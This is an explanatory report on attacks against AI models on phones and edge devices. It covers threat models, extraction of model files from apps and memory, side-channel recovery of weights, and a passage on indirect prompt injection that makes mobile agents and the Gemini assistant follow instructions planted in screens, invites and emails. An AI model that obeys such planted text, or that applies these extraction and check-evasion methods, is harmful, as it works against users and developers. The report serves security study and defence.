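# Adversarial attacks on pre-trained models that run on phones and edge devices: threat models and defences

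## What runs on the device, and what is an adversarial attack?

An on-device model is a machine-learning model stored and run on hardware close to the user, such as a phone, camera or car computer. Engineers call this hardware an edge device because it sits at the edge of the network. The usual alternative is a cloud model, where the app sends its data to a company's server, which runs the model and returns the answer. Most on-device models start as pre-trained models, which a developer has trained on broad data so that others can reuse them for many narrower tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or shortening an email.

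An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. In the narrow sense, the attacker alters an input, often so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers also use the term for planting hidden behaviour in a model or slipping instructions into text that a language model processes. They also study model theft, because a stolen model makes most other attacks easier. Local models pose a distinct security problem because anyone can buy a phone and study the model inside it for as long as they like. An attack developed this way may then work on every other phone with the same model.

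### One photo through a local model

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's runtime for edge devices, the software that loads a model file and runs its calculations. Google's introductory example uses MobileNetV2, a small pre-trained model that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Suppose a user photographs a dog in an app built this way.

The camera captures perhaps twelve million pixels. The app's code shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and separates each pixel into red, green and blue, so the photo becomes a list of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The code usually also rescales those numbers to match the range of the training data. The runtime opens the model file, which in the Android version of the example is stored among the app's assets. This file contains the weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the order of operations to perform with them. The runtime sets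 aside memory for input and output and passes the operations to the CPU, the graphics chip, or a neural processing unit (NPU) built for this kind of arithmetic. The model produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and the app displays the breed name that matches the highest score. None of these steps requires a network connection.

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides the same path into four layers: the input interface, the model file, the runtime, and the hardware isolation that may shield the computation from the rest of the phone. An attacker can interfere at any layer, for instance by changing what the camera captures or swapping the model file. The consequences depend on the app. A wrong dog breed is harmless, but the survey also describes an app that takes a photo of a user's skin and returns a melanoma prediction with a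 referral to a dermatologist.

A model file contains the model's weights and operations, specifies the format of inputs and the meaning of outputs, and can include the labels or vocabulary. Anyone with a readable copy therefore has close to a complete working model, which they can run on another machine.

### From pre-trained model to a file on a phone

Getting a model onto a phone mostly means making it smaller. Conventional on-device models take up megabytes, while language models take up gigabytes, according to *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025).

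Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Someone building the skin app, for example, might train MobileNetV2 on photographs of moles. The fine-tuned model often stays close to the public one, which attackers can exploit. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Quantisation stores the weights, and often does the computing, in low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers instead of 16- or 32-bit values. A product may use all of these methods or only one.

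Quantisation reduces the memory needed to load a model. According to Google, Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of a family of language models whose weights anyone may download, needs about 11.4 GB at 16 bits per weight, 5.7 GB at 8 bits and 2.9 GB at 4 bits. A version for phones, which uses only 2 bits per weight in some layers, needs about 1.1 GB. Rounding weights this coarsely after training can make a model perform worse, so Google simulates the rounding during training to let the model adjust to it, a method called quantisation-aware training. The phone's model then behaves almost like the full-precision original in ordinary use, but it may not fail in the same way on hostile inputs.

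The last step is packaging the model. LiteRT models use the file extension .tflite, models for Apple's Core ML framework use .mlmodel or the newer .mlpackage, and models for ExecuTorch, Meta's runtime, use .pte. Developers using ExecuTorch export the model as a graph of operations, rewrite the graph for edge hardware, assign parts of it to particular chips, and save the result, according to slides from the MLSys (2026) conference. Apple's tools convert models from other machine-learning libraries into the Core ML format. According to the developer guide *Core ML On-Device Inference*, Apple introduced another framework, Core AI, in June 2026 and named it the direction for new neural-network work.

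Large language models have changed how models are packaged for phones. A phone has no room for a separate multi-gigabyte model for every feature, so Chen and Iyengar's team at Google lets features share one base model and adds a small set of extra weights for each task. These weights are LoRA adapters, named after low-rank adaptation, the method that produces them. A weakness in the base model may affect every feature built on it.

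### What ships now, and why it runs locally

Apple announced its third generation of foundation models, built in collaboration with Google, in June 2026. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, or weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash storage, and the device copies parts of it into working memory as it needs them for a request. Apple reserves this model for its most capable chips, and its uses include dictation and more expressive synthetic voices.

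The Android counterpart is Gemini Nano, which was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026 (Android Developers Blog, 2026). Its newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4. Gemma 4 for Android comes in two sizes, both of which accept text, images and audio. E4B is for harder reasoning, and E2B runs three times as fast. In July, Google's Imtiaz and Montemayor (2026) announced Nano 4 on Samsung's new folding phones in *Optimize your apps for the next generation of Samsung Galaxy devices*. A month later, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that the Pixel 11 series had joined them. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* still lists only those Samsung and Pixel phones, seven models in all, under version 4, while dozens of other phones and some laptops run versions 2 and 3.

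Gemini Nano also runs on desktop computers, through the Chrome browser. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* includes page summaries, writing help, tab organisation and scam warnings among its uses. In spring 2026 some users were annoyed to find that Chrome had downloaded a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin without requesting permission. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reports that the installed models take about 4 GB, though Chrome requires about 20 GB of free space before it downloads them. These features do not yet work in Chrome on phones. Developers in Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* can already test them with Gemma 4 as the underlying model.

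Smaller models for cameras, microphones and motion sensors are widespread, though language models get most of the publicity. More than 250,000 applications use LiteRT, according to Google's *Build once, run everywhere*. PyTorch, the project that maintains ExecuTorch, says Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses run computer vision, speech recognition and motion sensing on the device. In vehicles, developers use local models to detect pedestrians and other cars, count passengers and spot road damage.

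Meta (2025) gives lower latency (the delay before an answer), privacy and offline use as its reasons for running models inside Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook. Google adds cost, since a call to a local model incurs no server bill, which matters a lot for features that run many times a day, such as proofreading. Rules in healthcare and finance often restrict sending personal data to outside servers, so privacy can be a legal requirement as well as a selling point. The speed advantage is less certain. Local inference removes the trip across the network, but the remaining delay depends on the device's hardware, according to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation. Google also lets app developers pass requests to its cloud models when the local one is missing or too weak, and Apple runs its three larger models on servers.

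### Adversarial examples and the terms around them

Here x is the list of 150,528 numbers that the dog photo became, and f(x) is the label that the model assigns to it. An adversarial example is a slightly different list, x′ = x + δ, for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) even though a person would give both pictures the same label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x′) = t. Researchers usually cap the change to make results comparable. A common cap lets no single number change by more than a small amount ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With colour values from 0 to 255, image experiments often set ε at 8, a change most people would not notice. The cap is only a convention for measurement. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, but it is still an adversarial example if it makes a car's camera misread the sign.

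Trying random values of δ rarely works. The efficient method uses the **gradient**, which is the direction and rate at which the model's output or error changes when its input or weights change. For the dog photo, the gradient of the error with respect to the input is also a list of 150,528 numbers. If the entry for the green value of one pixel is positive, slightly more green there increases the error. An attacker who has the whole list can change every value at once in the direction that increases the error, and many invisible changes add up to a wrong label.

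How easily the attacker gets that list depends on their access to the model. With **white-box** access, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient directly. Someone who has extracted a readable .tflite file from an app has this kind of access. With **black-box** access, the attacker sees only outputs, such as the breed name on the screen, and must use trial and error or some indirect method. **Grey-box** access lies in between, as when the attacker knows that a skin app uses a fine-tuned MobileNetV2 but lacks the fine-tuned weights.

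One indirect route relies on **transfer**, which happens when an adversarial example made on one model also works against another. The grey-box attacker could download the public MobileNetV2, craft an altered photo against it with full white-box access, and then try the photo on the skin app. The downloaded model is a **surrogate**, a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. An attacker could try the same approach on Gemini Nano 4, because its base model is public, but any given attack may not transfer, because Google has optimised the model further.

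**Root access** is full administrative control of a device's operating system. Android normally stops one app from reading another's private files or memory, but a program with root access can read both, and on many phones a determined owner can get root access. A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is an area that the hardware isolates from the main operating system, so even someone with root access cannot read the code and data inside. Many Android phones compare fingerprints in a TEE, and a vendor can also run some or all of a model's layers there.

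*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on the security of on-device models from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks in the narrow sense, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers aimed to protect intellectual property, which was the subject of only about a quarter of the attack papers. Much other machine learning research covers defences against adversarial examples, so their absence from the review is probably because they have seldom been tested on phones and similar hardware.

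### What changes when the model leaves the server

Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that local inference reduces exposure to network attacks and gives users direct control over the model and data. Running the model locally therefore helps protect the user's data, but it can put the model at risk because the person who controls the device may be the attacker.

A cloud provider handles every request, so it can keep records, limit the rate of queries and close the account of someone who sends ten thousand near-identical photos. An attacker with a local model can send millions of queries without anyone else knowing. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, does limit queries by giving each app a quota and refusing requests from apps in the background. But those limits apply only to apps that use the official interface, so they don't restrict an attacker who has a copy of the weights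 on their own computer.

Such a copy is possible because the vendor has handed over the file. Someone attacking a cloud model has to estimate gradients from its outputs, whereas someone with a readable model file can calculate them. Encryption, obfuscation (transforming a model so that it still works but is hard to read) and TEEs can make the file harder to get at. But the phone must still run the model, so the weights have to be usable somewhere on hardware that the attacker owns.

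An attacker who spends weeks on one phone may be able to use the resulting attack against millions, because the vendor ships the same weights to every device that runs the same variant of a model. Chrome tests the computer's graphics performance and then downloads a variant of Gemini Nano with about 4 billion or 2 billion parameters, and phones differ in the version they support. An attack on one variant may or may not transfer to another. Even among devices with the same variant, differences in cameras and chips can affect the result.

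Fixing a faulty model also takes longer on devices than in the cloud. A cloud provider can replace the model on its own servers and protect every user at once. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, and each update is a full download that requires an unmetered connection, so a laptop that rarely meets these conditions keeps the old model. On Android, Google distributes new versions of Gemini Nano through AICore, so app developers don't have to. But to replace a model packaged inside an ordinary app, the developer has to publish a new version of the app, and each user has to install it.

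## Who are the attackers, and what does each control?

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know and which parts of the system they can reach. For AI on phones, Huang and colleagues distinguish three adversaries by where each one interferes. An input-level adversary controls the data that goes into the model. A model-level adversary gains access to the model file, and an execution-level adversary watches or disturbs the computation while it runs. One person may move between these roles.

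### Three places to interfere

The input-level adversary sends the model a chosen input without changing the phone or the model. This attacker needs a way to deliver the input and some idea of the task, for instance that the app takes a photo and returns a dog breed. In stronger versions, the attacker also knows the model's weights and structure. The goal may be any wrong answer, one particular wrong answer, or the response that a hidden trigger sets off. Because the input looks ordinary and the app keeps working, the user may notice nothing wrong.

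A model-level adversary doesn't need to control any input. Installing the app is usually enough to get the model file, which is easier to find because apps that use the same runtime tend to store models in the same format and load them through the same functions. Some of these attackers want to steal the model by recovering its weights and structure for use elsewhere, which costs the developer money. Others want to alter it so that it gives the answers they prefer even on normal inputs, which harms whoever relies on the altered copy.

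The execution-level adversary targets data that exists only while the model runs, such as the decrypted weights of an encrypted model. An attacker who knows when the app loads the model, how it uses memory and which layers run inside a TEE (the hardware-isolated area described earlier) may be able to recover the model, the user's input or the intermediate results. One way to do this is to take full control of the operating system. Another is to use a side channel, an indirect clue such as timing or electromagnetic emissions. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that side-channel attacks typically require the attacker to run code on the same device or be physically close to it.

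Many attacks need more than one of these positions. Six of the eleven kinds of attack in the survey by Huang and colleagues require both input-level and model-level access. Typically the attacker studies the file to find an input that will fool the model, and then has to deliver that input.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, describe a hypothetical thief, Alice, who tries several ways to steal the model inside a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and other conditions. She downloads the app, but the developer has encrypted the model. She runs the app and searches the phone's memory for the decrypted model, but the developer has confined it to a TEE. She then monitors the data passing between the TEE and the rest of the phone, but the developer has shuffled it to make it uninformative. Finally, she sends the model chosen inputs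 and tries to train a copy on its answers, but the developer makes the answers misleading.

Alice begins as a model-level adversary and acts as an execution-level one in the next two steps. Her last step doesn't fit the three-part scheme very well, because she controls the inputs but uses them to copy the model, whereas the scheme's input-level adversary uses them to make the model fail.

### Is the owner the attacker or the victim?

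An attacker's realistic options depend most on who owns the phone. Someone attacking a model on their own phone can install any software they like and often get root access. They may want to copy the model or defeat a check it performs on them.

In an age check, the attacker can be the device's own user. Discord, the chat service, estimates some users' ages from a selfie, and it promises on its help pages that the processing happens entirely on the user's device. That protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves the camera and the model in the hands of the person being checked. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* describes a tool that replaces the user's face with a computer-generated man's. The tool's creator says it gets past the check. An attack like this requires neither the model's weights nor root access, and it harms Discord and anyone the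 age limit is supposed to protect.

When the owner is the victim, the attacker starts with much less control over the phone. They have to send something to the phone, place something in front of its camera or persuade the owner to install an app. Getting root access would require a serious break-in, and an attacker who had managed that could often read the victim's messages directly, with little reason to fool a model. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for execution-level attacks, which they consider practical on the attacker's own equipment but much more demanding against another person's live phone.

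The information at stake also differs. A thief can take a vendor's weights from a phone the thief owns, but needs access to the victim's phone to recover the victim's photos and dictation, which are stored only there. Training data is a partial exception. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training examples from a model's outputs. Someone with a local copy of a medical model could try both for as long as they liked, and the people exposed would be patients who may never have owned the phone or used the app.

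### Rehearsing on one's own device

An attacker who targets another user can still do nearly all the work on their own device. They install the same app or buy the same kind of phone, try altered inputs until one works, and then send the victim only that input.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes a rehearsal of this kind against the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser. The detector's model came with the browser, and although the code around it was unreadable, anyone could build a web page, open it in their own copy of Chrome and see whether a warning appeared. By testing many pages this way, researchers worked out which criteria the detector used. They then disguised a malicious page so that its maliciousness score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. According to the paper, the attack worked because the detector ran on users'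 machines, and a controlled remote server would have made it harder.

The Chrome attackers managed this without reading the model's weights. With the weights, they would have needed far fewer trials. Nayan and colleagues warn that a leaked model can help attackers deceive other users or get past security checks such as face authentication.

Testing an attack beforehand is most reliable when the attacker can reproduce the victim's conditions. An attacker who controls a web page can serve a stranger exactly the text that worked in testing. A sticker on a road sign is harder to test, because it will look different in other weather or through another car's camera. An email aimed at an assistant that summarises an inbox will sit among messages the attacker has never read, so an instruction that worked on a test account may fail there. The attacker also has to guess which version of the model the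 victim has, or find an input that works on several.

### Six attackers compared

Security engineers usually sort the damage from an attack by which property fails. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what should be secret, such as a model's weights or a user's photos. Integrity fails when someone corrupts an input, a model or a result. Availability fails when the feature becomes too slow, or uses too much power, to be useful.

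| Attacker | Who is harmed | Access needed | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of an image | The recipient | A way to message the recipient; ideally the same app to rehearse on | Integrity |
| Author of a web page | Visitors, or users whose assistants read the page | A page that people or their assistants will open | Integrity; confidentiality if an assistant gives away private data |
| Malicious app | The phone's owner | An installation on the victim's phone | Integrity; sometimes confidentiality or availability |
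| Distributor of a repackaged app | Anyone who installs it | A copy of the original to alter, and a way to distribute the result | Integrity; availability if the altered model wastes power |
| Device owner evading a check | The service that relies on the check, and people it protects | The owner's own phone | Integrity |
| Competitor copying weights | The developer | A copy of the app or device | Confidentiality |

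Someone sending an image may want to get it past a filter on the recipient's phone, such as the nudity warnings that Google's SafetyCore service supports on Android. They need no special access to the phone to send it.

Android normally keeps a malicious app out of other apps' data, but the app can still display text. That text can mislead a mobile agent, an AI system that operates a phone on the user's behalf. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of attacks on mobile agents, says they repeatedly read the screen, decide what to do next, and then tap, scroll, type or open apps. If a malicious app displays an instruction, the agent may treat it as part of the user's request.

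This is a form of prompt injection, in which text hidden in material that a language model reads makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, though researchers also use the term more broadly. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) separates direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types the manipulative text, from indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants the text in something the user's software will read. This matches the distinction between the owner as attacker and the owner as victim, and the attack on the mobile agent is indirect.

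An attacker repackages an app by taking it apart, changing the model or the surrounding code, and rebuilding it. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that interferes with how an app resizes, rotates or colours a photo before passing it to the model. They classify it as input-level, which is slightly odd, because the attacker must rewrite the app and never touches the photo. Distribution is the hard part, because the change doesn't affect copies that other people have already installed, so the attacker has to persuade them to install the new one. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point to third-party app stores as one reason mobile apps are especially exposed to tampering.

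Courts have already ruled on a case in which one company copied a competitor's model. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that detect visual patterns. It upheld a judgment against Yiruike for unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement.

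A casebook from Beijing's office for law-based governance, *科技法治典型案例集* ("Typical Cases on Technology and the Rule of Law"), puts the award at 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. Yiruike could not prove its claim that an outside firm had developed its effect independently. The judges inferred copying from the similarity, the lack of evidence for independent work and Yiruike's possible access to Douyin's model. The case does not establish that anyone extracted the model from a phone, so it is better evidence of the motive for theft than of the method. It also shows why Huang and colleagues add accountability, the ability to prove ownership after a theft, to the usual three security properties.

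### How realistic is control over the input?

Huang and colleagues call control of inputs a "strong and less practical" assumption for phones, because users normally decide what goes into the model. In their view, an attacker who has computed an adversarial photo still has to get it into somebody else's app. They consider model-level attacks more practical, since anyone can examine the model file in their own copy of the app.

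In many apps, the user supplies the input and a stranger has no obvious opportunity to alter it. A person worried about a mole, for example, takes the picture themselves. To make carefully chosen changes to individual pixels, an attacker would have to intervene between the camera and the model, which means already controlling part of the app or the phone. The same is true of a fitness tracker reading its wearer's movements. A published attack that assumes free access to inputs like these may be very weak evidence of danger to an ordinary user.

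But phones also process a lot of material that other people supply. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, in its web and mobile versions and in Google Assistant, delivered through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some also affected other apps, for instance by making Gemini start a Zoom video stream of the user. These results show that an outsider can get hostile text into an assistant without touching the victim's phone. They don't measure the weakness of any on-device model, because Gemini's assistant is largely a cloud service, but a local model that reads the same invitation would be exposed in the same way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* adds that a single poisoned resource can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

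The disagreement is mostly about which apps are being considered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that research on phone models has concentrated on image classification, where the user often takes the picture. For agents, they too list malicious prompts, poisoned app content and misleading sensor signals among the dangers. When software reads messages or web pages, an attacker can probably gain control of the input more easily than anything else, including a copy of the model. When the owner is the attacker, as with the age check, the attack is simpler because users control their own inputs.

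Street scenes fall somewhere in between. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but they can't choose the light, distance or angle when a passing car photographs it. Huang and colleagues open with an attack on a traffic-sign recogniser, in which the attacker plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates) and then puts the trigger on real signs. Placing the trigger is easier than getting the altered model into the victim's system, which this attack also requires. An attacker who uses an ordinary adversarial sticker doesn't need to alter the car's model, but the sticker has to work through whatever camera passes.

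## How do attackers get a model out of a device?

Attackers extract models in three main ways. In static analysis, they search an app's files without running the app. In dynamic analysis, they run the app and copy the model from memory. In a side-channel attack, they infer the model's structure or weights from signals such as the chip's power use. Static analysis is the easiest, and it is often enough because many developers leave the model in a readable file. Attackers need the other methods when the developer has encrypted the file or when software gives them no access to the model.

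### Finding the model file

Anyone can download an Android app's installation package and unpack it. Ordinary software consists of machine instructions that take effort to understand, but a model is usually a data file that a separate runtime processes. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) point out in *Breaking SafetyCore* that most developers use one of a few runtimes, because tuning the calculations for every chip is too much work for each company to repeat. Most of these runtimes are open source, so their file formats are public. An attacker can recognise a LiteRT file, for example, by the characters TFL3 starting at its fifth byte.

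Guyomard and colleagues at the company Skyld AI used this signature to find the image classifier in SafetyCore, the Android service behind the nudity warnings described earlier. They searched the files that the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6. The classifier was a readable LiteRT file, so they didn't need to extract it from memory.

File names are a less reliable guide. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. Their scanner therefore also looked for traces of known runtimes in each app's code. To separate encrypted models from readable ones, it measured each file's entropy:

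H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. A byte has 256 possible values, so H can't exceed 8. Encryption makes all the values about equally common, which pushes H very close to 8. Readable models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compression also raises entropy, so the scanner excluded compressed files.

Some developers compile the model into machine code, which leaves no separate model file to find. This makes extraction harder, but researchers have built tools that reverse the compilation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REDLC, which uses machine learning to recognise the compiled operations and then rebuilds a working model. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy, though an unusual model would probably be harder. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a newer tool for the same task.

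### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting a model adds little delay. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds. Samsung and Apple offer developers model encryption, which works well against a scanner that only reads files.

A standard runtime can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt the model first, which leaves a readable copy in the phone's memory. Some apps ship with the decryption key inside the package. When the key isn't there, an attacker can install the app on their own rooted phone and attach an instrumentation tool, which lets them observe and alter the app's function calls while it runs. They then use the feature that needs the model and wait for the decrypted copy to appear in memory.

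Sun and colleagues found that the most convenient moment to copy a model was just before the app released the memory that held it. By then the app has fully loaded and decrypted the model. Programs also release memory through a few standard functions, so the attacker can watch those and ignore the details of the encryption. This approach captured 12 of the 15 extracted models they describe individually. Their tool recognised a model by the names of its layers, or by finding a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file.

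Adding layers of encryption did not prevent extraction. One lending app in the study encrypted its models individually, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle, but the tool still found readable models in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the description of the model's expected inputs, which the researchers recovered by watching the decryption functions.

In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) intercepted the model as the app loaded it into the runtime. Their tool, AdvDroid, also works out which buttons to press to make the app load the model, which otherwise takes a lot of manual work.

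An attacker who only wants to use a model can leave it inside the app and call it from there. DeMistify, another tool in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, finds the relevant functions and writes scripts that run them, bypassing checks such as licence verification. It succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. This is a rate of successful reuse, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of models whose weights an attacker recovered.

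Running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the decrypted weights out of ordinary memory, but this defence also has weaknesses.

### How many apps protect their models?

*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) reported an early attempt to extract models on a large scale, which yielded 176 models from 71 apps. Three later studies scanned many more apps and also tried to recover protected models.

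| Study | Sample | Readable without decryption | Recovered despite protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 apps, of which 1,468 contained models | 41% of apps with models | 18 of 82 apps tried |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 apps from 2020–21, with 245 distinct models | 72% of distinct models | Models from 13 of 70 apps |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 app packages from 2020–23, with about 3,000 distinct models | 34% of distinct models; 49% of all copies | None of 10 models tried |

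The percentages of readable models don't form a trend, because the studies counted different things. Sun's team counted apps and treated only encryption as protection. The other two percentages are for models, and they depend heavily on whether a model that appears in fifty apps counts once or fifty times. Protection also varied by app store. In Sun's sample, 26% of the Google Play apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

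Some of the unprotected models are probably public and don't need to be kept secret. But Nayan's team found that the share of readable models rose between 2020 and 2023, even as more protections became available. They suspect that the tools suit too few apps, since many work only with one vendor's products or with TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning framework. Only about 7% of the models they collected were pure TensorFlow. When Sun's team contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

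Sun's team reports extracting models from 66% of protected apps, but that percentage covers only the 29 apps in which the researchers managed to run the model. They succeeded in 18 of those, which is 62%, not 66%. Of all 82 apps they tried, they succeeded in 22%, close to the 19% that Deng's team achieved.

Huang and colleagues conclude that model stealing remains "far from trivial", because developers can use custom encryption and runtimes. Deng's results support this. Of the 57 protected apps that defeated AdvDroid, 34 used encryption that the researchers found very hard to bypass. They also found 238 copies of models that ran on closed-source runtimes from companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. Only those companies had the documentation, so the researchers could at best send inputs to the models through the apps. In 35 apps they couldn't do even that, because they couldn't get a valid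 licence.

But several failures had little to do with the strength of the protection. Sun's team couldn't get some Chinese apps to run their models because the apps first required a local phone number or bank account. Nayan's team had the same problem when they tried Sun's tool on ten encrypted models, and the tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. A thief who wants one particular model could open the account and spend weeks on the app. The low success rates are therefore good evidence that low-effort, automated theft of protected models usually fails, but much weaker evidence that any one model is safe.

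One successful extraction can also affect many apps, because developers often buy the same face or document recognition software. The 18 models that Sun's team recovered appeared in 347 apps. One model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a real person, appeared in 81 apps. The study cites annual fees of $50,000 to $200,000 for an offline licence from one supplier, Face++, so a competitor may have good reason to extract a model manually.

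### Models held by the browser or operating system

These studies cover models that developers ship with their apps, but the large language models on phones and laptops are usually part of the browser or operating system.

Chrome stores Gemini Nano on the user's disk in the weights.bin file mentioned earlier, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Someone has posted a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The poster reports that it loads outside Chrome in MediaPipe, Google's toolkit for running models on devices. The poster first described it as a base model, one without training to follow instructions, but later noticed that it had received some, so it is unclear which version was extracted.

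Apple gives app developers an interface to its on-device language model. An app sends a request and receives the answer, but never handles the weights. AICore does the same for Gemini Nano on Android, so someone who unpacks an app that uses either service will find no language model inside.

Putting a model behind an interface restricts apps more than it restricts the device's owner. The weights are still in the phone's storage, and how easily the owner can reach them depends on encryption and on whether they can get root access. For example, SafetyCore is a system service that other apps call through an interface, but its classifier was a readable file in a well-known format.

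### Measuring the chip

A side-channel attack can work even when the software has no flaw, because a chip's physical behaviour changes slightly with the calculations it performs. Some of these attacks use a program on the same device. DeepCache, which Huang and colleagues describe, targets the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The attacker's program fills part of the cache, lets the model run, and then checks which of its own data the model has displaced. The pattern of displaced data gives clues about the model's operations and their settings. Another attack in the survey infers a model's architecture from the phone's power consumption.

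Recovering weights from physical signals takes much more measurement. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with graphics chips for running models on edge devices. They assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture and wanted its weights. The attack relies on the fact that the chip can't add up all of a layer's products at once, so it keeps a running total:

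sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

The attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous total sⱼ₋₁, but not the weight wⱼ. They try every plausible value for it, about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5. For each guess, they calculate the new total in millions of runs with different inputs. They count how many of the new total's bits are 1, or how many bits flip when it replaces the old total. These counts predict the strength of the chip's emissions in each run. The correct guess produces the predictions that correlate best with the recorded signal. Once the attacker knows wⱼ, they can calculate sⱼ and move on to the next weight.

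The researchers removed the heat sink, cooled the board with a fan, and placed an electromagnetic probe beside capacitors near the chip. An oscilloscope recorded ten billion samples a second. They used an identical board to learn at what point in the recording each weight leaked. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that they collected about 15 million traces over ten days on the older Jetson Nano. Aligning the traces took another day or two. On the newer Orin Nano, each step took only one day.

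After that, extracting each weight took five or six minutes. Horvath and colleagues demonstrated the attack on small groups of weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image model. At six minutes each, extracting a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years. The attacker can divide the work among many computers, so the researchers think a well-funded group could extract a moderate-sized model. Stealing a language model with billions of weights this way looks far less practical.

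In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered a model's architecture, which BarraCUDA assumes the attacker already knows. They attacked a different chip, Google's Edge TPU. They worked through the target model one layer at a time, which avoided testing every possible combination of layers. For each layer, they ran many candidate designs on the chip, recorded the emissions, and kept the candidate whose signal best matched the target's. A motorised table moved their probe over the chip to find the spot with the strongest signal.

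The attack identified each layer's settings, including its type, size and activation function, with 99.91% accuracy on models that included MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. It did not recover the weights. In an interview republished by CISO2CISO, Kurian said the team could completely recreate a neural network within a day, which overstates what the published attack recovers. The researchers assumed the attacker could run other models on the same device and set the target model's weights to zero. Someone with that much control over the model file might be able to learn its structure more directly.

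An attack that works on one edge chip may need a lot of new work to run on another. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate method for recovering the hardware configuration of accelerators built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Nayan and colleagues tried two older side-channel tools on models from real apps, and neither worked. One couldn't process the models' log files, and the other supported only outdated hardware.

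Horvath and colleagues and NC State, where Kurian's team worked, say that the teams behind both chip attacks informed the manufacturers. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. That advice may help a factory that keeps its cameras behind a locked door, but a company can't prevent physical access to a device it has sold to the attacker.

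## How is an extracted model used to compute an input that fools it?

An attacker who has extracted a model file can run the model forwards, from a photo to a label. To compute an adversarial example efficiently, they also need the gradient. Training software such as PyTorch calculates it by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the output. Runtimes for phones usually omit backpropagation because making predictions doesn't require it. LiteRT gives no access to gradients, and many of its models store their weights as integers, which training software can't differentiate.

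The attacker therefore has to rebuild the model in software that can compute gradients. Published tools now do most of this work automatically.

### What quantisation hides

The most common way of turning weights into integers is affine quantisation. It uses two constants, a scale s and a zero point z, to convert a weight w into a stored integer q:

q = clip(round(w/s + z), q_min, q_max)

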